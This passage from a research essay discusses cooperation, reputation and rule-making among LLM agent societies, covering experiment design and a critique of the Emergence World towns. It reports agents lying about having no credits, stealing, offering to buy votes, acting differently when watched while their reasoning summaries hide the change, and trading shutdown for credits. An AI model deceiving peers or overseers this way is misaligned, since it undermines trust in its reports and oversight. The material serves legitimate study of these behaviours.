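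Zhu and colleagues also ran the game without the stored reflections in which agents reviewed their experience. Some weaker models cooperated less, but the reflections were not the main cause of cooperation. A context reset can remove everything, not just the reflections, so the result supports the distinction between the two memories but doesn't prove that the bearer's memory is unnecessary.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports an equally large effect among twenty GPT-4o mini agents, some described as public-spirited and others as selfish. A reputation system raised cooperation from 9% to 93% in a prisoner's dilemma, from 19% to 85% in an energy-saving programme and from 17% to 98% in an investment game. Most of the effect came from ratings based on direct dealings, since removing gossip alone lowered cooperation by only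 two to four percentage points. Every agent also kept a description of its own standing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an agent's own memory from that of the community's.

Hu and colleagues reply that this system worked because names and configurations stayed fixed and nobody tried to manipulate it. They are right that the evidence is limited. The two experiments show that the loop can work among language models when its conditions hold, but neither let an agent escape a bad record by changing its name.

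Reputation may not be the best way to get agents to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with repeated play, contracts and trusted mediators, using six models and four games. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation under the four arrangements increased when the researchers simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common, a process that resembles the selection in Nowak and Sigmund's model.

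Language models also tend to judge leniently. About 90% of the gossip in Ren and colleagues' simulation was positive, and *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) found current models too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably in the long run. It recommends a stricter principle for groups, under which members help only when everyone in the group has a good reputation. A ledger full of praise would reduce the useful q, because defectors with good scores would go unpunished.

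A tester can separate the two memories by running the same society in four versions. In one, the agents keep both their own notes and the public ledger. In the others, they lose the notes, the ledger or both between sessions. If cooperation holds without the notes and fails without the ledger, the ledger is sustaining it. *SODE* (2026) separately measures whether agents treat partners according to their scores and whether they change their own conduct when others are watching. It uses single-round games, so that agents can't be returning favours.

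An agent can respond to its own record while the text is in view, but only if the entry is specific enough to act on. A score of two out of five means little to agent 7 if it has forgotten the job. If the entry reads "Promised 100 repairs, finished 30, gave no warning", the agent can promise less next time. Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference when they replaced written gossip with a bare 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits, and even when they had one, several models still did worse than with written gossip.

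People seldom need to explain an offence to the offender, who usually remembers it. An agent may not remember its offence after a context reset, so writing ledger entries that the offender can learn from would be a small but telling adaptation to resets.

### What to attach the record to

Suppose agent 7 reads "c. 1950" in a caption as a copyright notice, when it means "around 1950". Agents 4 and 9 run on the same weights, so they may well make the same mistake. This correlation makes their extra ballots nearly worthless, but it also makes each agent's record informative about the others.

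Pooling the records of agents with the same instructions could save the group a lot of testing. If ten such agents have each dated 30 captions without a mistake, a ledger organised by name holds ten short records. By the statisticians' rule of three, the error rate after n flawless trials is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 10% for each agent alone and 1% for the ten together. An eleventh copy could start with the record of all 300 captions, so it would not have to build up trust as a newcomer.

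But a flawless record on captions is no evidence that the new copy will repay a loan. The best place to attach a record depends on the kind of conduct it describes.

| Record attached to | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Covers skills and blind spots that all copies share | Blames careful set-ups for careless ones |
| Configuration | Stays closest to what produces the conduct | Any small edit may wipe the record |
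| Memory file | Captures what one agent has learned | Others can copy, edit or poison the file |
| Owner | Rests with someone who is hard to replace and has money to lose | Can't tell one owner's agents apart |

A record attached to the model has the widest reach. The 2025 AI Agent Index, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that most of the agent products it covered ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a handful of records would cover much of the market. The company that trains the model could also respond to a bad record by retraining it, which no instance can do for itself. But a single copy among millions hardly affects the score, so it has little to gain from behaving well. A provider may also update the model without changing its name, so the record must specify the exact version.

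Attaching the record to the configuration solves that problem but creates a loophole. If any edit clears the record, an operator can erase a bad one by changing one word in the agent's instructions. If small edits don't clear it, someone has to decide which edits count as small. The group could treat a changed configuration as a new agent that inherits part of its parent's record, good or bad.

A reputation for expertise can sensibly be attached to an agent's memory file. If agent 4 gives good advice because of its notes on copyright, a copy with the same notes deserves the same trust. An agent that loses its file should lose that part of its reputation, even though its name and weights are unchanged. The group also needs to know who can write to the file, given how easily attackers have planted false memories.

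An agent's record on money and promises naturally belongs to its owner. Hu and colleagues attribute the reputation of companies, which also have no bodies, to the shareholders, executives and employees who suffer when that reputation is damaged. An agent with an identifiable owner can draw its reputation from that owner in the same way.

The agents can find which record to change by repeating the failed job with one part replaced. If a fresh copy with the same instructions and no notes also misreads the caption, the fault is probably in the weights or the instructions, and trying new instructions will show which. If the fresh copy reads it correctly, agent 7's notes are the likelier cause. Because models vary from run to run, the group should repeat each test several times. It can avoid much of this work by recording the model version, instructions, memory file and owner with every result,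 so that later readers can sort the ledger by whichever one matters.

Agent 7 can also use a ledger of this kind to answer its question about 4a and 4b. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, offspring start with a score of zero instead of inheriting their parents' image. Starting the copies at zero would discard what the group knows about them, since both have the weights and notes that earned agent 4 its good name. But if each copy inherited the good name and then kept a separate record, agent 4 could use 4b for a fraud and keep 4a's record clean. The copies should therefore both inherit agent 4's record for checking licences, and a broken promise by either should count against both.

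If agents treat one agent's mistake as evidence about others on the same model, the clearest sign in a log would be that they recheck the others' work too. After agent 7 misreads a caption, for example, the group might recheck the dates that agents 4 and 9 supplied because they run on the same model. Human gossip seldom works like that, but carmakers recall every car of a model when one part fails, so the idea could still come from training data. If a group never does this, the tester should check that the agents could find out which model their colleagues run on before concluding anything from it.

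## Setting up a test that separates invention from recall

Researchers can't tell from one log whether the archive agents worked out a rule from their situation, remembered it from training data or picked up a cue in their instructions, because the agents would behave the same way in all three cases. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, recommend turning the properties of a society into variables that can be adjusted separately. For the archive, that means running the same group many times, changing one fact about the agents' situation at a time, and seeing whether their rules change with it.

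### Eight versions of the archive

The tester can vary three conditions. The ten agents run either on one model or on a mixture of four. The software either keeps each agent's memory file between sessions or deletes it. An agent can either copy itself, including its notes and conversation, or only start a blank helper. Combining these conditions gives eight cells, and twenty runs in each cell make 160 in total.

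The cells should differ only in these conditions. A shared folder has to survive resets in every cell, since otherwise no rule could outlast a session. Copying also makes a group bigger, and size alone can change what a group settles on. Blank helpers let every group grow, so a difference between the cells is less likely to come from size. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had groups of GPT-4o agents agree on a label, "Dog" or "Cat", for the same thing. Among eight agents the winner varied from run to run, but 800 agents consistently settled on "Cat", because the large group amplified a slight preference that chance could outweigh in the small one.

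The choice of model matters even more. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran twelve models through the same repeated game and found cooperation rates from 0% to 100%. If every one-model cell used the same model, the tester could not separate the effect of shared weights from that model's habits. Each of the four models should therefore supply five of the twenty runs in every one-model cell.

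The agents also need something to disagree about. Lee and colleagues argue that a planner, an executor and a reviewer working on one program don't form a society, because none of them has an objective of its own. So each archive agent should get its own collection to look after and its own credits to spend on it.

Before the first run, the tester writes down which rule each condition predicts.

| Condition | Rule that would fit | Where the rule should be rarer | Human form that would suggest recall |
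|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Agents discount matching ballots or look for outside evidence | Mixed-model groups | One vote per agent, with the tally treated as proof |
| Memory wiped | Agents record promises and offences in enough detail for an offender that has forgotten them | Groups that keep their notes | Bare ratings attached to names |
| Copying allowed | Copies share one vote and divide credits and debts | Groups that can start only blank helpers | Wills and heirs, although no agent ends |

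The memory prediction is the weakest, because a detailed public record is also useful to agents that remember. The tester should expect such records to be more common in the predicted cell, not absent from the others. Publishing the predictions with a time stamp prevents anyone from adjusting them later. Bin Tareaf put the analysis plan online about three hours before the first recorded run.

### Tools and events

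The agents need a way to send messages, the shared folder, a ledger that anyone can edit and a status page that lists each agent's model, parent and starting time. They should not get a voting button, a form for wills or a star rating. The status page should have the same columns in all eight cells, so that only the entries differ. The publisher's software can run whatever work the ledger shows as paid for, up to a fixed amount of computing time. When agent 4 splits, the software adds no line to the ledger for the copy, so the agents have to decide what the copy owns.

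Agents could instead write their rules as programs. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery, propose laws in Python and pass them by majority vote, and the software then carries them out. The tester can rerun these laws exactly, unlike rules written as prose in a shared folder. But the software also limits what a law can do. Rehm's checker, for example, rejects any law that creates money.

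Agents are unlikely to write rules for problems they never meet, so the tester can schedule the same events in every run: a caption that the models tend to misread, a close vote on the budget, a loan, and a broken promise shortly before a session ends. In runs that allow copying, the indebted agent should also have a reason to split, such as two urgent jobs to do at once.

### What 160 runs can detect

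The unit of analysis is the run, not the agent. If ten agents adopt a rule because one of them proposed it, that is one observation, so twenty such runs give twenty observations, not two hundred. Repeating the run matters because agreement can start by accident. In Tanaka's account, the next agent treats one agent's arbitrary choice as evidence, and the group can reach consensus on something that nobody preferred at the start.

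If a rule never appears in one cell, it must appear in at least 5 of the 20 runs in another for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.047) under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing proportions in small samples. Four runs would not be enough (p = 0.11). The rule's true frequency must be about 32% to give an 80% chance of seeing it in five or more runs. The test is less sensitive when a rule is moderately common in both cells.

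| Comparison | Runs on each side | Difference the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One cell with another | 20 | About 48 percentage points, such as 26% against 74% |
| A condition on with the same condition off | 80 | About 23 points |
| Whether one condition changes the effect of another | Four groups of 40 | About 45 points |

Crossing the conditions is efficient, as the middle row shows. Each condition is on in four cells and off in four, so every run counts towards all three main comparisons. The design is poorly suited to detecting effects that depend on a subtle combination of conditions, such as a rule that appears only when agents share a model, lose their notes and can copy themselves.

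Testing several predictions also raises the chance of a false alarm. Holm's correction, a common remedy, requires the smallest of three p-values to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. To meet that threshold, a rule absent from one cell would have to appear in at least 7 of 20 runs in the other. Comparing every pair of cells would take 28 comparisons and raise that requirement to 9 runs.

In Rehm's experiment, when fish were plentiful, the group survived without anyone starving in 52.5% of 40 runs when the agents could not make laws, and in 75.0% when they could. The difference has a p-value of 0.035 on its own, but 0.211 after correction for six related tests. The laws may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

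### Reading the pattern across cells

If a rule appears only where the condition that calls for it is present, the agents are probably responding to that condition. If it appears everywhere or nowhere, recall or the designers' setup is a better explanation. Suppose copies share a vote in 30 of the 80 runs that allow copying and in 2 of the 80 that don't. That would be good evidence that the agents were responding to copying, since the two groups of runs otherwise had the same models, tools and work. If 75 runs in each group instead gave every agent one vote, that would suggest the agents were following the usual form.

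The inference can go wrong in a mixed group. Suppose only one of the four models ever proposes discounting ballots, and it always does. The proposal would appear in 5 of the 20 runs in a one-model cell but in all 20 runs of a mixed cell, because every mixed group contains that model. The two cells would differ even though no model behaved differently between them. Breaking the one-model results down by model would reveal this.

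A condition can also prompt recall. The word "parent" on the status page may remind a model of what it has read about copies and elections, and the agents may then adopt a remembered rule without checking whether it suits them. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, recommend creating situations in which rival explanations predict different behaviour, which here means a situation where the remembered rule is wrong for the agents.

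Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, rejecting gave the responder 40 points, so it made sense to refuse anything lower. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at 40. Another, Qwen3-32B, began to refuse low offers but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the human one, and accepting those offers earned it fewer points than rejecting them would have.

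In the archive, the equivalent test is a vote in which each copy has inspected a different box of photographs, so one vote per model no longer fits. If the agents still discount matching ballots because "copies count once", they are applying the rule by rote. If they count each ballot here but discount matching ballots when every copy has read the same caption, they have probably understood why copying matters.

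### Institutions built into the tools

The designers' choices can produce an institution even when no tool is named after it. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that artificial markets gave different results under different exchange rules, even though supply and demand stayed the same. In *Emergence World* (2026), an experiment with simulated towns, every agent was explicitly told not to steal, hoard or use violence, so a norm against theft there would be weak evidence that the agents can invent norms.

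The way a ballot presents a law can strongly affect the vote. Rehm collected 2,382 votes from eight models on versions of one law that removed a member from the fishing group. When the preview named an agent that the law would remove immediately, 8% of voters approved. When the removal would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no victim, 55% approved. Most voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not simply missed it.

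The tester can check whether a tool shapes the agents' choices by changing it and repeating some runs. For example, if one vote per agent becomes far more common when the agents get a voting button, the button explains much of the voting. If it is just as common without the button, the habit came from the models.

### Hints in the prompt

A single sentence in the prompt can affect agents' behavior more than the conditions a tester wants to study. When fish were too scarce to feed everyone, Rehm's agents 91% of the time accepted a law that removed them if the prompt mentioned a duty to the community, but only 2.5% of the time if it told them to act in their own interest.

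A hint can also be as small as one word. Perrault and Wilder told GPT-5.6 Sol that another instance would receive a duplicate of its entire context window, and called that instance either its "continuation" or its "fork". The model often agreed to be shut down in exchange for 10,000 credits for a continuation, but almost never for a fork. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that models cooperated at different rates when told that they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent". Disclosing the copying therefore has its own effect, and a tester who announces it in a dramatic paragraph adds a second treatment.

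*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language models, suggests that such problems are common. Six recent models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered the agents unnecessarily, and in 65.2% of cases they could tell from the instructions what the experiment was about. The first figure is rough, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges. The audit also reran five experiments, including one in which groups of three agents had appeared to sort themselves into stable patterns of friends and enemies, as a well-known theory predicts. The share of stable patterns fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when the agents had to infer their relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt.

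Before the main runs, the tester shows the instructions to fresh instances and asks what the experiment is probably about. If they answer "whether AI agents invent new forms of voting", the prompt needs rewriting. The tester then runs the experiment with several wordings of the same facts, because harmless-looking edits can change the results. Listing two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of Bin Tareaf's models. If a result appears with only one wording, the tester attributes it to that wording.

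### Human steering

On open platforms such as Moltbook, people can tell their agents what to post. In a laboratory, experimenters are more likely to steer agents by sending a helpful reminder partway through a run, giving a promising group an extra session, or restarting a dull one. They can guard against this by automating the events, fixing the number of sessions in advance, forbidding human messages during a run, and reporting every run, including those that crashed.

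Automation can introduce a bias that nobody intended. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six model families draft constitutions for a community of AI agents. One model played all the characters in each of 40 sessions. The software loaded the characters in alphabetical order, so the same one always spoke first. That character supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, against about 15% for each of the other regular members. The archive's software should shuffle the order in which agents act.

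### What the models may already have read

People have written about voting among copies for decades, including in proposals for uploaded minds, and models may have learned the rules people proposed. A tester can't remove that writing from a finished model, but can ask single agents in isolation what they would choose and compare their answers with what the group does.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies naming conventions and is a good model for this comparison. The experiment put 24 agents, all running on the same model, in a group. At each step, the software paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent saw only its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. The list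 appeared in a new random order each time, so the agents could not agree by choosing the first item.

Ashery and colleagues ran up to 40 groups for each of four models. The groups settled on shared names, usually within 15 rounds. A round has as many encounters as there are agents. Some names won much more often than others, possibly because the agents had preferred them from the start.

When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories to choose between the letters Q and M, the agents picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. An unbiased chooser would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time (p = 0.116), so the test did not detect a preference. Yet groups of these agents settled on M more often than on Q.

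The cause was how agents reacted to their history. After a match, an agent kept its name 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch it switched 97.3% of the time. By the third encounter, agents no longer treated the two letters equally. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Overall, the chance of choosing M had risen to 56.3%, and further encounters reinforced M's lead.

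In another case from the same study, the groups only reproduced a preference their members already had. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, lone agents overwhelmingly picked A, and the groups always settled on A. A tester who had watched only the groups might have described both this outcome and the earlier one as emergent conventions.

With 10,000 trials, the comparison cannot rule out a true preference of up to about 52% for M, and Tanaka's work shows that large groups can amplify weak preferences. The lopsided reactions are also a property of individual agents, though they appear only after particular histories. The study shows that groups can arrive at something their members did not start with, but it does not show that they can work out a fitting institution, because no letter suits a group better than another.

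Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have reproduced published experiments. They showed the game's instructions to fourteen models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that is not in any model's training data, although they admit that this is hard for behaviour that anyone wants to study.

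In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that every model they questioned described the game as having one opponent, not a population. If the models were following a memorised two-player script, pairs would keep using their first shared name, which would hinder agreement across the group. Such a script would also not explain why some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established name without outside pressure. The reply is a strong argument that the models did not recall which name wins, but it is less decisive on whether they bring a general habit of converging, which some of them clearly could describe.

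For the archive, the tester can describe each of the eight situations to fresh instances of all four models and ask what rule they would choose. Fifty answers per model and situation come to 1,600 short replies, far less work than the main runs. If lone agents propose a shared vote for copies about as often as groups adopt one, the group contributed little. This comparison can't show whether the lone agents remembered the rule or reasoned their way to it, but whether their answers change with the conditions is evidence on that question.

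Another baseline, which follows from the Q and M result, is to give a lone agent the group's log up to the moment before somebody proposed the rule. If the agent proposes the same rule, the history prompted it and no debate was necessary. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a convenient method, in which software copied each of 50 agents, with their memories, at set checkpoints without disturbing the run. A tester can question such copies freely because their answers never reach the group.

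### From announcing a rule to solving the problem

The claim that agents invented a voting rule can mean that they announced the rule, followed it, enforced it, or solved the problem with it. The tester should record each separately.

Agents can easily announce institutions. The 40 constitutions in Ricaud and Galushko's experiment contain 627 clauses, including 86 on ending an agent. Of those 86, 27 demand due process or something similar without naming anyone to decide the case. Ricaud and Galushko call this hollowing, because the agents borrowed the language of an institution but not the institution itself. They also found misfiling, in which agents treated a new problem as its nearest human equivalent, for example by classing changes to one's own code as a kind of learning. In a third kind of failure, the agents extended a human idea to a case that breaks it and didn't notice. Several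 constitutions require an agent's consent before anyone restores it to an earlier state, but none addresses whether that consent still binds the restored agent.

Unusual wording is weak evidence that a rule is new. Ricaud and Galushko compared numerical representations of texts to measure how far each clause was from human constitutions and from digital-rights law. The only clause extremely far from both let an agent use at most 2% of its daily computing allowance to replicate itself, and required 70% of the "resource-stewards" to approve anything beyond routine maintenance. This is a quota combined with a licence, which human regulators use all the time. As its designers acknowledge, the measure responds to vocabulary as well as ideas, so it is better for choosing which clauses to read than for scoring invention.

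To measure how often agents follow a rule, the tester divides the number of times they obeyed it by the number of times it applied. The tester should count only occasions when obeying meant giving something up, such as a ballot whose result the rule reversed.

A tester can observe enforcement only when somebody breaks the rule. The tester can add an agent that copies itself just before a vote and claims two ballots. A short program should control this agent, because a model may not stay in the role. Ricaud and Galushko included a hostile character in half their sessions, and in two of the six model families it voted for every proposal. Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting agents with a fixed strategy, which always used a rival name. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. In the archive, the tester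 can check whether the other agents reject the second ballot, and whether they still do so after a reset.

A rule can work as written without solving the problem. In Bin Tareaf's public-goods game, players contribute to a common pool and can pay to punish one another. Models bought punishment in most runs, but four of the nine models with enough data contributed less than they did in the version without punishment. Punishment usually raises contributions in human groups. Rehm found a similar result under severe scarcity. When a single agent could pass laws alone, every law to expel a member took effect, but only 15% of groups avoided starvation. With a stocked treasury, 27.5% did, mostly by sharing and without expelling anyone.

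For the archive, the tester should choose the measure of success before the runs, whether that is correct licence decisions, a constant total of credits after a split, or loans repaid. The best comparison is a replay from the same checkpoint with the rule deleted from the shared folder. If the results are no worse, the rule was not improving them.

Someone then has to read 160 logs. Coders should not know which cell a log came from, so the software should hide the status page and replace agents' names, though remarks about copies will sometimes reveal the cell. Two people should code a sample independently, and a language model can code the rest if it agrees with them. The measure of agreement should be Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a rule appears in 10% of runs, a coder that always answers "absent" agrees with a perfect coder 90% of the time but has a kappa of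 zero. The models that judged prompts in *The PIMMUR Principles* had kappas between 0.24 and 0.61 against human judges, which is too low to use such models without checking.

Coders should also give more weight to actions than to explanations. Perrault and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choices when other agents could see them, but the summaries of its reasoning often understated the change or left it out.

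### What a null result would mean

If no group in the 80 runs with copying makes copies share a vote, then by the rule of three the true frequency is probably below 4% for those four models with those tools, instructions and events. That would be good evidence that such groups seldom invent the rule unprompted, but only weak evidence that they cannot.

A null result could also mean that the agents never opened the status page, that the vote didn't matter enough for anyone to stuff it, or that someone proposed the rule but it was voted down. Of 2,171 proposals in Rehm's main runs, 16.9% would have expelled a named member, and only 1.6% of those passed. A tester who recorded only enacted laws would have missed one of the agents' most frequent ideas. The archive logs should therefore include rejected proposals and every visit to the status page.

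Opposing effects can also cancel out. Perrault and Wilder argue that if a change should alter the practical value of an action but behaviour stays the same, this counts against a practical motive, provided that no other effect hides the response. Copying might not meet that condition, because it gives agents a reason to limit the votes of copies but also gives the agents that copy themselves extra votes to defeat the limit.

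Finding a rule equally often with and without its condition doesn't show that the condition makes no difference. If there are 80 runs with the condition and 80 without, and the rule appears in exactly half of each, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +13 percentage points. Bin Tareaf set margins in advance and accepted two results as equivalent only if the whole interval lay inside them. This interval is too wide for a margin of ten points, so the tester would need more runs or a more modest claim.

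A null result can also depend on the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's study, Llama 3.1 agents never settled on a shared name under the standard instructions but always did when given a self-interested character. The tester should repeat a null result with other wordings and add a problem with an obvious remedy, such as two agents overwriting the same file. If the groups don't make a rule even for that, the setup probably discourages rule-making. If they solve the file problem but still give every copy a full vote after somebody has stuffed the ballot, the case for recall is much stronger.

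## Reading the Emergence World experiment

*Emergence World*, an experiment by the New York company Emergence AI, covers a small part of the design above. The company ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for fifteen days in spring 2026. Four towns used a single model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT agents, three Gemini agents and three Grok agents. The towns were otherwise identical, with the same ten characters, map, tools and starting rules.

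### A town hall with a 70% rule

The agents live in a world with more than forty places, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and act through more than 120 tools. An agent's energy falls constantly, and restoring it costs credits. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Each agent starts with three credits and earns more by describing its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants.

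The researchers wrote a constitution of five articles, which the agents can amend. Agents submit proposals at the town hall, and a proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. A separate language model, the administrator, then carries out the decision, which may be to add an article to the constitution, register a tool, or create or remove an agent.

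The constitution required agents to vote and to use independent judgment, and their instructions told them not to "simply vote 'for' everything". The Claude agents came close to voting for everything anyway. The table combines the study's results with figures that Tyl (2026), in *Five Worlds, Five Fates*, read off the company's graphs.

| Town | Proposals | Votes | Votes in favour | Votes per proposal | Agents alive at the end |
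|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 58 | 332 | 98% | 5.7 | 10 |
| Gemini | 26 | 161 | 73% | 6.2 | 10 |
| Grok | 10 | 35 | 80% | 3.5 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | None cast | 0 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixed | 59 | 178 | 63% | 3.0 | 3 |

The fourth column gives the share of votes in favour, not the share of proposals that passed. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* mistakenly reported that the Grok town passed 80% of its proposals. That town cast about 28 votes in favour, enough to pass at most four proposals while all ten agents were alive. More could have passed later if the threshold fell as agents died, but the town never added an article to its constitution.

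Emergence AI's researchers regard 55% to 85% in favour as a healthy band, with anything lower indicating gridlock and anything higher rubber-stamping. The mixed town's 63% is inside the band, yet they describe it as near gridlock, while the company's web summary, also titled *Emergence World*, calls it the strongest evidence of real debate. Both descriptions are defensible, because the band starts at 55% but proposals need 70% to pass, so one with 63% support fails. The band also doesn't measure whether a town decided well, since an even split over foolish proposals would look much the same as an even split over hard ones.

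### Do identical weights produce unanimity?

Shared weights aren't enough to make agents vote alike, or at least not for every model. Of the four single-model towns, only the Claude town voted almost unanimously. In the Gemini town, the ten agents cast about one vote in four against the proposal. The GPT-5-mini agents didn't vote at all.

The voting procedure could have exaggerated the Claude town's agreement, but it can't easily explain a figure as high as 98%. Proposals passed automatically at the sixth additional vote, and the average of 5.7 votes suggests that most ballots closed at about that point, before three of the agents had voted. If one of the nine other agents had opposed every proposal and the agents had voted in random order, the opponent would have voted before the sixth yes two times out of three, casting about 39 no votes across the 58 proposals. The town recorded about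 seven. Early closing would have hidden much more dissent only if opponents tended to vote late or not at all.

Several other explanations for the 98% remain.

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be especially agreeable. Tyl mentions the suggestion that the town's near-unanimity reflects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is dealing with. If so, a single Claude agent would approve most proposals too, and the group would add nothing.
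- The proposals may have been easy to support. Ten independent people would also approve a series of harmless rules, and none of these proposals had a known right answer against which to check for shared mistakes. The effective number of votes therefore can't be worked out from approval rates.
- Agents had a reason to trade support. Getting a proposal accepted restores "influence", one of the needs that the software tracks for each agent, so an agent that votes for its neighbours' proposals may expect the same in return. The researchers found about 25 explicit offers to buy votes in the Grok town, though across all the towns they could confirm only two completed deals, one of them a straight swap of votes.
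- Agreement may have spread by imitation. Deepak Akkil, who built the towns, told Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. Support for proposals could spread like this even among agents with different weights.

Dissent is also hard to interpret. Anchor, the town's "conflict mediator", had instructions to manufacture productive conflict, and Flora, the "resource strategist", had instructions to lobby agents before votes. Some of the opposition in the Gemini town may have arisen only because Gemini followed such instructions more readily than Claude did.

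The mixed town offers a better comparison, because agents on the same model and agents on different models vote there on the same proposals. If each agent had kept the approval rate of its model's own town, the two GPT agents had again not voted, and the others had voted equally often, about 82% of the mixed town's votes would have been in favour. The actual figure was 63%. Agents may disagree more with agents on other models than with agents on their own model, which would mean that shared weights matter after all.

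But the mixed town also had a lot of arson and theft, which gave its agents more to disagree about, and its agents behaved differently from those in the single-model towns in other respects too. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and in 0.4% in the mixed one. To separate the two explanations, one could check the mixed town's ballots to see whether its eight pairs of agents on the same model agreed more often than its 37 pairs on different models. The researchers list the raw votes among the data they release.

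Shared weights had clearer effects outside the town hall. All ten GPT-5-mini agents died because they did too little to survive, and violence broke out among the Grok agents within hours. These look like weaknesses that copies of a model share, although deaths in the same town were not independent. Agents get some of their credits from grants they vote to one another, so a group that neglects voting can run out of credits together.

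Agents with identical weights also didn't have identical interests. Copies of Grok punched one another and stole one another's credits. In the peaceful Claude town, agents told their neighbours they had no credits left and were about to shut down, though the ledger showed they had credits to spend. The researchers confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, but many repeat the same claim to several neighbours. This agrees with Hao and Ho's finding that models don't ordinarily regard an identical copy as themselves. One vote per agent is a reasonable way to divide resources among copies that lie to one another to get credits.

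### A seventh member who never arrived

The mixed town came closest to making a rule about its own membership. After seven of its ten agents had died, the survivors prepared for a new one. The town hall marked the proposal for it, *The Seventh Node: Lux v1.07 (Metabolic Auditor)*, as implemented. The survivors also had a welcome protocol and a Chronicles Restoration Act on the town's founding history and its duty to keep an archive. Kade and Lovely, the two agents running on Claude, published a letter telling the newcomer that its arrival "changes everything".

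The letter's argument came from distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together. Byzantine fault tolerance is a group's ability to reach agreement even when some members fail in arbitrary ways, including by telling different members different things. To tolerate f such members, a group needs at least

N ≥ 3f + 1

members in total. A group of three can't tolerate any, and a group of four can tolerate one. Kade and Lovely wrote that Lux would bring the town from N = 3 to N = 4.

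To see why three are too few, suppose Lovely tells Kade that it supports a plan, but the third survivor tells Kade that Lovely opposes it. Either Lovely gave two different answers or the third survivor is lying, and Kade can't tell which. With a fourth member who also heard from Lovely, Kade can go by the majority of the reports. The proposal's name doesn't match this count. It may date from when six agents were alive or refer to the formula, since seven is the smallest group that can tolerate two faulty members.

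The agents were right about the formula, but it only partly fits their situation. It applies to groups whose members have to rely on one another's reports. The town hall recorded every vote, and no agent had a tool for altering the records, so Kade could have looked up how Lovely voted. The formula also takes the number of faulty members as given. Kade and Lovely share weights and might make the same mistake. A town of four would then have two faulty members, and it would need seven members to tolerate them. Running Lux on a model that none of the survivors used would have reduced that risk, so a tester reading the log should check whether any agent raised this option.

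If the 70% threshold counts only living agents, the voting rule gave the survivors a simpler reason to want a fourth member. With three voters, two votes are only 67%, so any one agent could block a proposal. With four voters, three votes are 75%, so a proposal could pass with one member opposed or absent.

Lux never appeared in the list of residents, and the records contain no new agent in any of the five towns. The administrator was responsible for creating agents after a successful vote, so the failure may have been the platform's. The mixed town got a tool called "lux_v107_audit", which agents used three times. When the researchers checked the agents' messages for false statements, they counted an agent's reference to Lux as misinformation about a "nonexistent agent". That seems harsh, because agents could read at the town hall that the proposal had been implemented. A tester should therefore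 record both the status the software displays and what actually happened, because agents may act sensibly on a false status.

The episode offers some evidence of invention, but not much. Fault tolerance is an idea from computing, and a group of people would be unlikely to justify a new member this way. But it is also a textbook idea that the models had certainly read about, and the agents used it to support an institution that the platform already offered. The welcome letter and the duty to preserve a founding history resemble how a club or small town might receive a newcomer. The agents had gone beyond announcing a rule and begun preparing for it, but without Lux they could not find out whether a fourth member would have solved anything.

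### What the towns could and could not test

The questions in the earlier section on recording agents' conditions show how little of the problem the experiment covers.

| Condition | In Emergence World | Consequence for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Yes in four towns, partly in the fifth | The only condition that varies |
| Instructions | Ten different roles, the same in every town | Agents with identical weights still had reasons to differ |
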